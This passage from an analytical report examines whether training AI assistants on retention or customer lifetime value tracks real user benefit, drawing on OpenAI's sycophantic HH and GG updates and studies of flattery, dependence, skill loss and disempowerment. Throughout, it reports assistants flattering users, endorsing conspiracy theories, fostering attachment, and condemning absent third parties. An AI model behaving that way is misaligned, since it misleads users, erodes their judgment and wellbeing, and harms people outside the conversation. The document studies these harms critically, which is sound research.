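Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the second account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A candidate model known internally as HH did best in OpenAI's A/B tests, both on users' preferences and on daily return visits. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone warned that HH praised users extravagantly and did too much to prolong the chat. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that testing did not explicitly flag the problem, unless the discussion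 took place outside the formal tests.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also identify the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update called GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Sam Altman had written that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by restoring an earlier version. In August, OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default, and in February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

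Critics of retention metrics can argue that OpenAI used one to approve HH, a harmful version of ChatGPT. Return visits were supposed to show that users found ChatGPT useful, and HH scored highest on that measure. The staff who saw the problem had no quantitative evidence to counter the result.

Defenders of lifetime value as a training objective can reply that the flattery probably came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure single sessions, and that a brief launch test is weak evidence about lifetime value. Users turned against HH within days. If OpenAI had kept a group of them on it for a year, many might have left, and a firm that waited for that result would have rejected the update.

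The backlash supports this defence less than it seems to, because users who complain do not necessarily leave. The protests came from OpenAI's most vocal users and were about flattery so crude that it became a joke. When one of them proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI withdrew HH after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, long before cancellations could have shown up in its figures.

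GG is a better test of the defence because people used it for much longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that through the spring and summer some people came back daily for hours while ChatGPT agreed with everything, "with devastating consequences". They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that some people kept using the product heavily while it was harming them, but not what share of harmed users stayed, since the reporters were looking for people who had come to harm. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message suggests that the pressure to raise activity was working against the safer model, though stronger competition may also have been hurting the company's numbers.

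Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have made HH flattering, but testing for return visits did not screen the flattery out. Given what happened with GG, it is doubtful that tracking return visits for a few more months would have exposed the problem.

A long holdout could settle the matter. Suppose OpenAI had kept random groups of subscribers on GG and on the previous version for a year. If many more of the GG group had cancelled, the defenders would be right that the launch test was too short. If the GG group had cancelled at the same rate or stayed longer, OpenAI would also have approved the sycophantic model when judging by lifetime value.

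Besides counting cancellations, OpenAI would have to ask people in both groups how they were doing and check whether those who fared worst were among those who left. Sceptical users might cancel because flattery irritates them, while the users it harms stay on. OpenAI would then drop the model for a reason unrelated to the harm, and might keep a subtler version that irritated nobody.

OpenAI could narrow the disagreement without experimenting on anyone by publishing how much HH raised daily returns, how long the test ran, and the results of any holdout it kept that spring. A rise of 0.05 percent would suggest that staff read too much into noise or a trivial gain, while a rise of 5 percent would mean that users strongly favoured a model OpenAI soon judged unfit for release.

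### Bad sessions and established users

The hope that a longer horizon will catch problems depends on bad experiences driving people away. Goel and Hegde (2026), in *The eval signal that predicts 3x agent retention*, examined whether they do at Amplitude, which sells software for analysing how people use products and had added an AI agent to it. The study covered more than 20,000 people who were already regular customers. An automatic system graded each session with the agent on a four-level scale, from clean success to dead end. In the following weeks, users in all four groups returned to the agent at rates within about 5 percent of the average.

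The first session mattered much more for people new to the agent. Four weeks later, those whose first session had gone well were returning at about 2.6 times the rate of those whose first session had gone wrong. The "3x" in the title refers to people who had also saved something the agent made for them. Goel and Hegde say this group returned three times as often as people whose first session had failed, but their chart shows nearly seven times as often. The threefold difference is between people who saved something and people who had a clean session but saved nothing.

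This correlation comes from a vendor that published it to promote a tool linking session grades to retention. Nobody assigned good and bad sessions at random. Amplitude's heaviest users ask the agent harder questions, so their sessions fail more often, and their loyalty could hide damage from those failures. Customers put off by early failures may also have already stopped using the agent, leaving an unusually patient group.

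There was a gap between the grades in the fourth week, when people with clean successes were 3 percent above the average and people with dead ends were 3.6 percent below it. A large video platform would greatly value a difference of that size, but Amplitude gives no margins of error, and with 20,000 users split into four groups, the difference could be partly chance.

If the pattern is real, it weakens the case for relying on churn to expose an assistant's faults, because established users supply most of a firm's lifetime value. They can at least see a dead end, whereas a customer who unknowingly puts a wrong chart from the assistant in her report has even less reason to leave.

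## Why people stay without benefiting and leave after being helped

Amplitude's established customers came back to its agent at nearly the same rate whether their last session had gone well or badly. An objective built on retention works only if staying is a reasonable sign of benefit, and this result casts some doubt on that. The best argument that staying is such a sign starts from two different decisions people make about an app. They decide whether to open it, and once it is open, they repeatedly decide whether to continue.

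### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who thinks of refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take them away. The paper's model splits a user into an impulsive self, who reacts to the item in front of them, and a reflective self, who plans ahead. The impulsive self can prolong a session, but only the reflective self decides whether to visit. The researchers take the reflective self's preferences to be what the person really wants. They also assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so anything that goes wrong in the model comes from misreading behaviour.

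Suppose Nadia watches decorating videos in the evening. Four numbers describe her session. Each video she wants to watch is worth v to her on average, and W is the value of whatever else she would do with the time. After each video, she still wants more with probability q. Each video also has a probability p of hooking her impulsive self, in which case she watches the next one whether she wants to or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

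On average, Nadia watches 1/(1−q) videos that she wants, followed by p/(1−p) that give her nothing and cost her W each. So

net benefit = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

If v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, she wants ten videos and gains half a unit from each. The table shows what happens as the videos become more moreish but no better.

| Moreishness, p | Videos per visit | Net benefit per visit | Does she visit? |
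|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0 | −0.67 if she went | No |

Nadia's sessions are longest, at 15 videos, when p is five-sixths, but she gains nothing from them. If p rises any further, she quits abruptly. A team that judged the videos by session length would see steady improvement until she quit.

Session length depends on the choices of both selves, but the reflective self decides whether to visit. If Nadia keeps coming back, her visits must be worth more to her than the alternatives, and a firm that tracked retention would at least find out when that stopped being true. This is a better defence of retention than the loose idea that happy customers stay.

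The argument is also weaker than it looks, because Nadia visits just as reliably when p is 0.8 as when it is zero, even though her benefit is four-fifths lower. In this model, a visit shows that the benefit is positive but not how large it is. The argument also holds only if Nadia correctly forecasts how long she will get stuck each time.

### Reading benefit from the timing of visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to recover the size of the benefit. The four researchers, all at Meta, let the frequency of someone's visits rise and fall with their experience. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. (Seismologists use it for aftershocks.) A user's rate of visits at time t is

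λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁·e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂·e^(−β₂(t−t′)) ]

where the sum runs over all past sessions, at times t′. The base rate μ covers visits that would happen anyway. The average number of extra visits that a session sets off is α₁ through impulse and α₂ through its usefulness. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ control how fast the two effects fade, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

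Both α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw. The platform already describes each item by a list of features. For each user, the method looks for the two sets of tastes that best explain when they came back, one for what hooks them and one for what benefits them. It then recommends the items that score highest on the second set alone.

In their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set the decay rate of impulsive pull (β₁) to 4 and that of useful pull (β₂) to 1. If time is measured in days, impulsive pull halves in about four hours and useful pull in about 17. If two sessions each lead to half an extra visit on average, but four-fifths of the effect comes from impulse in the first and from usefulness in the second, about 55 percent of the extra visits would come within six hours of the first session, compared with 30 percent for the second. The sessions differ in when users return, even though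 the number of extra visits is the same. Kuaishou's RLUR, which earns a higher reward the sooner a user returns, would therefore score the first session higher.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if the decay rates differ and some technical conditions hold. When they made the rates equal, their estimates of the simulated user's tastes were badly wrong. With different rates, the method found the most useful items available. Recommending by engagement delivered about half as much utility, even when what hooked the user conflicted only slightly with what benefited them.

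These results come from synthetic data generated by the model itself. The proof shows that a platform can distinguish a pull that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but the whole method depends on the assumption that the slow one is "utility". Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that someone may keep returning while their goals go unmet, and they leave long-term addiction out of the model. They argue that return visits should still be a better guide to utility than clicks, because earlier studies found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention.

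Some field evidence suggests that wasting people's time drives some of them away. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied what they call tolerance, when people carry on with something they have already realized they don't want. In two surveys with more than 10,000 responses in total, people connected tolerance with wasted time, frustration and lower trust. On shopping and video platforms, it was associated with lower activity. When a large video platform stopped treating such viewing as a sign of interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67 percent, a large gain by the field's standards. But Zou and colleagues also warn that people may return "out of habit, compulsion, or lack of alternatives".

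### Habits that last for weeks

The best measurement of habit comes from an experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, some earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less.

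So an hour on these apps makes further use more likely for weeks. The System-2 method would attribute such a slow effect to usefulness. That might sometimes be right, because habit can also reflect learning how to get more out of a product. But a second treatment suggests that much of the use in this case wasn't useful. Some participants could set daily limits on their own apps, and in most cases they couldn't override these immediately. Without being paid to, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which suggests that not all of their time on the apps was a considered choice.

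Allcott and colleagues put the two treatments into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, cause 31 percent of the use they recorded, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment took place early in the pandemic and used volunteers, although adjusting the sample to better match the country's population raised the estimate.

It also tested how well the reflective self foresees habit and plans for it. Participants underestimated their future use by only about 4 percent. But those who were due to be paid for cutting back knew about it three weeks in advance, and someone who took habit into account would have started early to make the paid weeks easier. Their early response was only 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who plan for their own habits. They could foresee the habit when asked about it but mostly ignored it when deciding how much to use.

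They may still have been better off with social media than without it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that the overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. It compares this with estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. A person can gain a lot from a product and still use it more than she wants to. Her staying is then evidence that the product is worth having, but it doesn't show the firm that she would prefer a version that took up a third less of her time.

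### Subscriptions that nobody reconsiders

A visit at least requires someone to act, whereas a subscription continues until the customer cancels it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses bank card replacements to estimate how many people are paying for something they no longer want. When a card expires or goes missing, its replacement has new details, and the subscription typically ends unless the customer enters them.

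Einav and colleagues used a payment card network's records to track subscribers to ten large American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. About 2 percent of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 percent in each of the two months around a card replacement. Their spending on groceries and fuel recovered completely, so people had not simply abandoned their card accounts.

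The economists then fitted a model in which subscribers reconsider a service only in some months. They estimated the monthly chance of doing so at 18 percent on average, and below 5 percent for one service. At the average rate, someone whose $20 plan has stopped being worth it makes between four and five more payments, about $91 in all, before she next thinks about it. This inattention raised the ten services' revenue by an average of 87 percent, with a range of 14 to 230 percent. Customers of the most affected service stayed for 14.2 months, whereas fully attentive customers would have stayed for 3.9.

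Some subscribers who left when their card was replaced may still have liked the service, but not enough to fetch their card. Einav and colleagues therefore use a second model in which every subscriber pays attention but finds it a nuisance to act. In that model, inertia accounts for even more revenue, 120 percent on average. The data can't distinguish inattention from the nuisance of acting, though the economists think inattention matters more.

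The records end in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so they don't show how many people have forgotten that they pay for an assistant. But the lifetime value formula can assign a higher value to customers who forget. If Nadia forgets her plan, her questions no longer cost the firm $8 a month. Her margin rises from $12 to $20, and at the same retention rate her value rises from $202 to $337, though she now gets nothing from the plan. Counting visits instead of payments would correct this mistake but introduce another, because habit inflates visits.

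### Memory that would be a nuisance to rebuild

The nuisance in the second model is a switching cost, and an assistant can create one that a newspaper can't. Many assistants now store facts about their users between conversations. After a year, Nadia's has stored details about her clients, her prices and how she likes her invoices worded. Suppose that giving a rival the same information would take her a couple of evenings, which she values at $120. If she looks a year ahead, she will switch only if the rival is worth at least $10 a month more to her. So if the two were worth the same to her at first, her current assistant could become worth $9 a month less and she would still renew.

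The assistant remembers more about a subscriber the longer she uses it, so she would tend to become more likely to stay even if the answers never improved. An analyst comparing long-standing subscribers with new ones might mistake this for growing satisfaction.

An assistant that knows a subscriber's prices writes better quotes, so a subscriber who stays for better answers is benefiting. But others may stay only because starting again elsewhere would be tedious. A firm could tell these reasons apart by giving a random group of subscribers a copy of their stored memory in a form that rival assistants can read. If that group left at the same rate as everyone else, the firm could be more confident that people were staying for the answers. If many more of them left, the difficulty of moving had been keeping some subscribers from leaving.

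### Products that people wish did not exist

Even when people choose freely and carefully to stay, their staying can be misleading evidence that they benefit. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with American college students in which the answers could have real consequences. According to their summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), TikTok users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average, which would usually be taken to mean that TikTok makes them better off. When they were asked to suppose that fewer people on campus were using it, the average fell to $39.

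The researchers then asked what it would take for the students to accept switching TikTok off for the whole campus, themselves included. On average, the users would have paid $24 to make it happen. Students most often said they used it anyway because they feared missing out on what everyone else was doing. Results for Instagram were similar.

In the two-self model, W is the value of the alternative to visiting. When all of a student's friends are on TikTok, an evening away from it is worth less, so W falls and her reflective self correctly chooses to visit. Her visit shows that using TikTok is better for her than being the only one without it, but not that she is better off than if it had never existed. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can therefore raise demand by making non-users worse off, without improving the product.

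The study covers students and social media, and assistants may not work the same way, but something similar could happen. If every other decorator in town uses an assistant to send quotes within the hour, Nadia may have to subscribe just to keep up, and all of them might prefer the days when a quote could wait until Friday. Customers would at least get their quotes sooner. But comparing two versions of the assistant wouldn't show how the decorators felt, because the users of both versions would face the same competitors.

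### Help that ends the need

Retention can also understate a product's benefit when someone leaves because it worked. A pupil who passes the exam and stops paying the tutor, or a client who recovers and stops seeing the counsellor, looks the same in the firm's records as someone who gave up.

Dating services are the standard example, and one algorithm now trains them on retention directly. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a large dating platform, people with few matches were much more likely to leave within a month, and that the first few matches made the most difference. The paper's system, MRet, estimates how each user's chance of staying depends on their number of matches so far. It then chooses whom to recommend by adding the expected gains in retention for the person looking and the person shown. A match raises retention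 more for someone with none than for someone with fifty, so MRet directs more attention to people whom other systems neglect. In tests on simulated data and data from a Japanese dating platform, it kept more users than systems that maximize matches or distribute exposure fairly.

For a lonely user with no matches, this is probably an improvement. But a match only means that two people liked each other's profiles. In the simulation, the chance of staying rises to 95 percent at a satisfactory number of matches and towards 100 percent beyond it, which leaves out users who meet someone and delete the app. MRet's objective doesn't distinguish that outcome from other departures, so a couple who left together would count as two lost users. Retention is in the user's interest for most of the search, but not at the end, when they have found a partner.

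*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (2025) offers a counterargument from economic theory. It analyses a monopoly that charges people for access to possible partners. Even if people pay only while they are single, the firm that maximizes revenue has no incentive to distort the search to keep them single longer. Roughly, this is because people will pay less per month for a slower service. If finding a partner is worth $600 to someone, she might pay up to $300 a month for a service that takes two months, but no more than $50 a month for one that takes a year, so the slower service earns no more from her.

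That reasoning holds only if customers know how well the service works before they pay and the firm can charge more for working faster. Neither condition holds inside a training run. The subscription costs $20 whatever the assistant does, so the system can raise lifetime value only by changing the assistant's behaviour. The training objective could therefore reward prolonging a customer's search even if the firm's pricing department had no reason to do so.

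Tutors face a subtler version of the problem, because a pupil who quits in the second week learns nothing. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) mention in *Recommendation and Temptation* that Luis von Ahn, creator of the language app Duolingo, acknowledges a trade-off between teaching users well and keeping them. One of the three researchers once rented the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Good material doesn't help people who never open it, so some effort to hold their attention is in their interest. How much effort depends on what they would otherwise be doing. Anwar and colleagues conclude that for a student who is putting off revision, the best recommendation may be a dull one or none at all.

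### What a cure is worth

Suppose a firm is choosing between two versions of an assistant that helps people with insomnia. Both have Nadia's $12 monthly margin and a discount rate of 1 percent a month. With the first version, people sleep a little better on the nights they use it, and 95 percent of them renew each month indefinitely. The second version cures them, so they renew at the same rate until their third payment and then leave because they no longer need it.

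| Version | Value per new customer |
|---|---|
| Endless treatment | $202 |
| Cure | $34 |
| Cure, and one customer in ten brings in another | $38 |
| Cure, and five customers in six bring in another | $203 |
| Cure, and half the customers stay on for other tasks | $202 |

An objective built on lifetime value scores the treatment almost six times as high as the cure. Customers could correct this by leaving the treatment once they saw that it wasn't solving their problem, but about 35 percent of them would have to leave every month before the cure had the higher lifetime value. A customer who sleeps slightly better with the treatment and has never heard of the cure has little reason to leave.

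Referrals from cured customers can reverse the ranking, but only if there are many of them, because the friends get cured too and each is worth only $34 plus whatever their own referrals bring. If one cured customer in ten brings in another, referrals add only $4 to the value of a cure. Five in six would have to do so for the cure to match the treatment, assuming the treatment brings in nobody and ignoring the delay before the friends sign up. The textbook figure is that about half of referred customers would have joined anyway, in which case the firm would need closer to five referrals for every three people it cured.

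New tasks are a more promising route. In the last row, half of those who would otherwise have left after the cure find another use for the assistant. Because they now trust it, their monthly retention rate is 98 percent instead of 95, and each is worth $404 from then on. That is just enough to make up for the half who leave. If curing people didn't make them more loyal, all of them would have to stay for the cure not to reduce customer lifetime value.

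A general-purpose assistant is much better placed here than a single-purpose app. Once Nadia is sleeping well, she may still want help with her taxes. She pays a flat fee, so when she stops writing at three in the morning, the firm spends less on serving her without losing revenue. If that cut its monthly cost from $8 to $6 and she stayed as long as before, her value would rise from $202 to $236. A counselling app can't count on people having another reason to stay once they feel better. Slingshot, for example, chose prompts for its mental-health chatbot, Ash, by how many people returned the next day. That figure falls by the same amount whether someone feels well enough not to return or has given up on the chatbot.

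## Harms from assistants that cost the firm nothing

When an assistant causes harm at little or no cost to the firm, the explanation is usually ordinary. The user may be unable to detect the harm, may notice it but not connect it with the assistant, or may like the behaviour that causes it. She may find out too late for her departure to matter much to the firm, or the harm may fall on someone else. These explanations overlap. Some harms may even increase retention, because people may come back more often to a product that harms them in a way they enjoy.

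To show that a harm is churn-neutral, researchers have to measure both the harm and whether the people who suffered it kept using or paying for the product. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give good evidence for several harms but contain very little data on what the affected users did next, so for most of these harms, the claim that they cost the firm nothing is still an inference.

### Advice that users can't check

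When the assistant wrongly told Nadia to deduct the full price of her van, a letter from the tax office eventually exposed the mistake. If it had overlooked a deduction worth $400 a year, no official would have written to tell her she was paying too much. She would have renewed every year, pleased at how quickly she had finished her tax return, and the firm would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

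People with nobody else to ask are the least able to catch an assistant's errors. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. Some asked about medication doses, infant care, immigration or credit card debt, and some said they were asking Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Only 22 percent mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, though others may have done so without saying.

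In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In about 50 cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and appeared to have acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users showed no regret and continued to believe the theories.

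The researchers also sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those in which a user had adopted a false belief were more likely than average to have a thumbs up. Those in which a user had acted on Claude's advice against their own values were much less likely to have one, and these users had often said they regretted it. So people rated Claude lower only when they noticed the harm.

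That contrast is partly a result of the method, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one of the signs for identifying the second group. The ratings also cover one conversation at a time, so they don't show whether the people with regrets used Claude less afterwards or whether the believers kept using it.

### Skills that fade without an obvious cause

Even a user who knows that something is wrong may blame the wrong thing. If Nadia wanted to learn bookkeeping but can't balance a month's accounts alone after a year of having an assistant do them, she may decide that she is just bad with numbers. She can't compare her skills with those she would have had if she had done the books herself.

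The assistant's help also hides any loss of skill while users still have it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available, then alone again. In the last stage, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The scores of those who used AI had overstated how well they would do without it. However, participants chose whether to ask for help, and weaker solvers may have asked more often.

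Randomized trials of AI access give firmer evidence, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards. That gap of 0.74 standard deviations puts the average engineer in the AI group below roughly 77 percent of the other group. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's performance while they had it but lowered their performance by about 0.42 standard deviations once they had to work alone. The loss was mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

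By contrast, a trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants and a supervised test, found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split between engineers who worked through the problem with the AI and those who delegated it. People chose how to work in both trials, so other differences between them may explain the split. Still, the most likely explanation is that delegating the work causes the damage, and that an assistant can teach people who use it to learn.

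Some evidence from programmers covers a longer period. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice linked to AI use was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite international competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI in a way that adds to their practice, but an observational study can't establish that.

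A lost skill is not always a harm. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when someone who now has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. The case against the assistant is stronger when the person was trying to learn, as the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study were, or would need the skill if the assistant made a mistake.

These results cover skill and test scores, so they don't show whether people who learned less kept using AI or blamed it for learning less. It is reasonable to expect that they kept using it, since people need an assistant more when they can't do a task alone, but this is an inference without data to support it.

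### Flattery that people prefer

Flattery is the best-studied example of harmful behavior that people enjoy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did when giving advice. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them.

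Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to approve of the user's actions or to one instructed to disapprove. Afterwards, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other. They were about half a point less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also rated the replies 9 percent better and trusted the chatbot more. Their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13 percent higher.

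In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel, read a reply and wrote a message to the other person. An analysis of such messages found that 75 percent of people apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after a flattering one.

It is less clear that the flattery did harm in the live chats, where people discussed real conflicts. The imagined quarrels came from posts where readers had blamed the writer, so people who felt more in the right were probably mistaken. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the disapproving one may have caused part of the gap by making people contrite. The 13 percent figure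 for continued use reflects what people said they would do after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they did it.

Many participants called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Besides liking what it did, they hadn't recognized it as flattery, which makes them even less likely to leave because of it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in its main trial. Most of them held 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a control group held none. People with the flattering version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They spent as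 much time with other people as before. The difference seems to come from comparing people with the chatbot, because they felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. Someone in that position could easily conclude that her friends had become worse listeners, and so not connect the change to the chatbot.

This trial comes closest to measuring both a harm and continued use. About 16 percent of people in the AI groups dropped out, with no significant difference between the three versions, so the flattery apparently made people less satisfied with others without making them more likely to drop out. But the researchers paid participants and added a $10 bonus for finishing, and subscribers have no such reason to stay. With only about 350 people in each group, a difference of five percentage points in dropout could also easily have gone unnoticed. In Nadia's example, even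 a one-point fall in monthly retention costs the firm $29 per subscriber.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering version won 54.6 percent of the choices. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People chose after three exchanges with each version, when they had no way of knowing about the loss of a fifth of a point of satisfaction. A defender of the product could argue that feeling understood is worth that small loss, but these choices don't show that users would agree.

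Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to interactions with each kind of disempowerment potential. They then tested whether a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would correct for this. They invented 360 conversations designed to lead Claude to take over the user's judgment, sampled 32 replies to each and selected those the reward model scored highest. Selecting more strictly did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Training on such scores therefore wouldn't remove the behaviour, though it might not create it.

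Users also push for agreement. Anthropic found that Claude flattered users in 9 percent of conversations in which they asked for guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships, the topic on which they disputed its answers most often. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't.

Newer models flatter users less. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as the version before it in a test on relationship advice. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, says flattery fell by more than two-thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5, by OpenAI's own measure. Both companies got these figures by testing for flattery itself, which they could not have measured from churn data.

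### Dependence and late discovery

In the earlier example, where subscribers all quit when they discovered a harm after five years, the firm lost only about $5 for each person who had signed up. Dependence can make that loss even smaller, because by the time subscribers discover the harm, they may find leaving itself unpleasant.

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran one of the larger trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after adjustment for their starting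 levels. The regression coefficient for daily time was 0.03 for loneliness, on a four-point scale, and 0.10 for dependence, on a five-point scale.

Because participants decided how long to talk, loneliness may have caused the long chats. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier or less lonely overall. But the heaviest users were doing worst, so time spent is a poor sign of benefit whether or not the chats caused the loneliness. On an ad-supported plan, those users would also be among the firm's most valuable customers.

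The effects of the more expressive voice are hard to separate from those of longer use. Fang and colleagues found that, among people who talked for the same amount of time, those with this voice were less dependent than those who used text. But people with the voice also talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and longer use was associated with more dependence. Holding time constant therefore leaves out any effect the voice had on dependence by keeping people talking.

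*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that randomized a chatbot's warmth. The researchers made five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed growing interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

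In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But over the month, people with warm versions showed more attachment. They reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, a difference that widened with time, and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with cold versions.

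Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between wanting something and liking it, and Kirk and colleagues think the two had begun to separate among their participants. They classified 23 percent as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. Giving people a warm version instead of a cold one produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

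The effect of a longer test would therefore depend on what the firm measured. Over four weeks, people's ratings of how engaging they found the chatbot would correct much of the first day's enthusiasm for warmth. But counting how many people came back might strengthen the case for warmth, because the wish to return was growing.

That is still a prediction, because participants had agreed to talk every weekday, so their use couldn't show how often they would have come back by choice. The best behavioural sign of attachment was that 44 percent chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end. The harm is uncertain too. The trial found that warmth brought no health benefit, which doesn't show that it did damage. The harm may be the loss of whatever people would otherwise have done with the time.

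In Kirk and colleagues' study, attachment and appeal were both highest with a moderately warm version of the model, and people reacted against the warmest one. The study also scored 100 existing models and found that the typical one from 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unmodified model to that peak. A firm that tested different levels of warmth and kept the one people wanted most would probably end up near the peak.

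None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks, so they couldn't detect a harm that takes years to appear. The argument that a firm's figures miss such harms rests on the arithmetic of discounting and ordinary customer turnover.

### People outside the conversation

Nadia, a hypothetical user, complains to her assistant that her sister hasn't repaid a loan. The assistant has heard only Nadia's account. If it calls the sister selfish and drafts a cutting message, Nadia may be delighted, and any harm to the sister won't lead her to cancel a subscription because she doesn't have one. *Position* attributes this omission to the habit of measuring satisfaction one user at a time.

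Anthropic found that Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person in a dispute was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's account. Sharma and colleagues identified 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe risk that Claude's moral judgments would replace the user's own. In some of them, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely disputed them.

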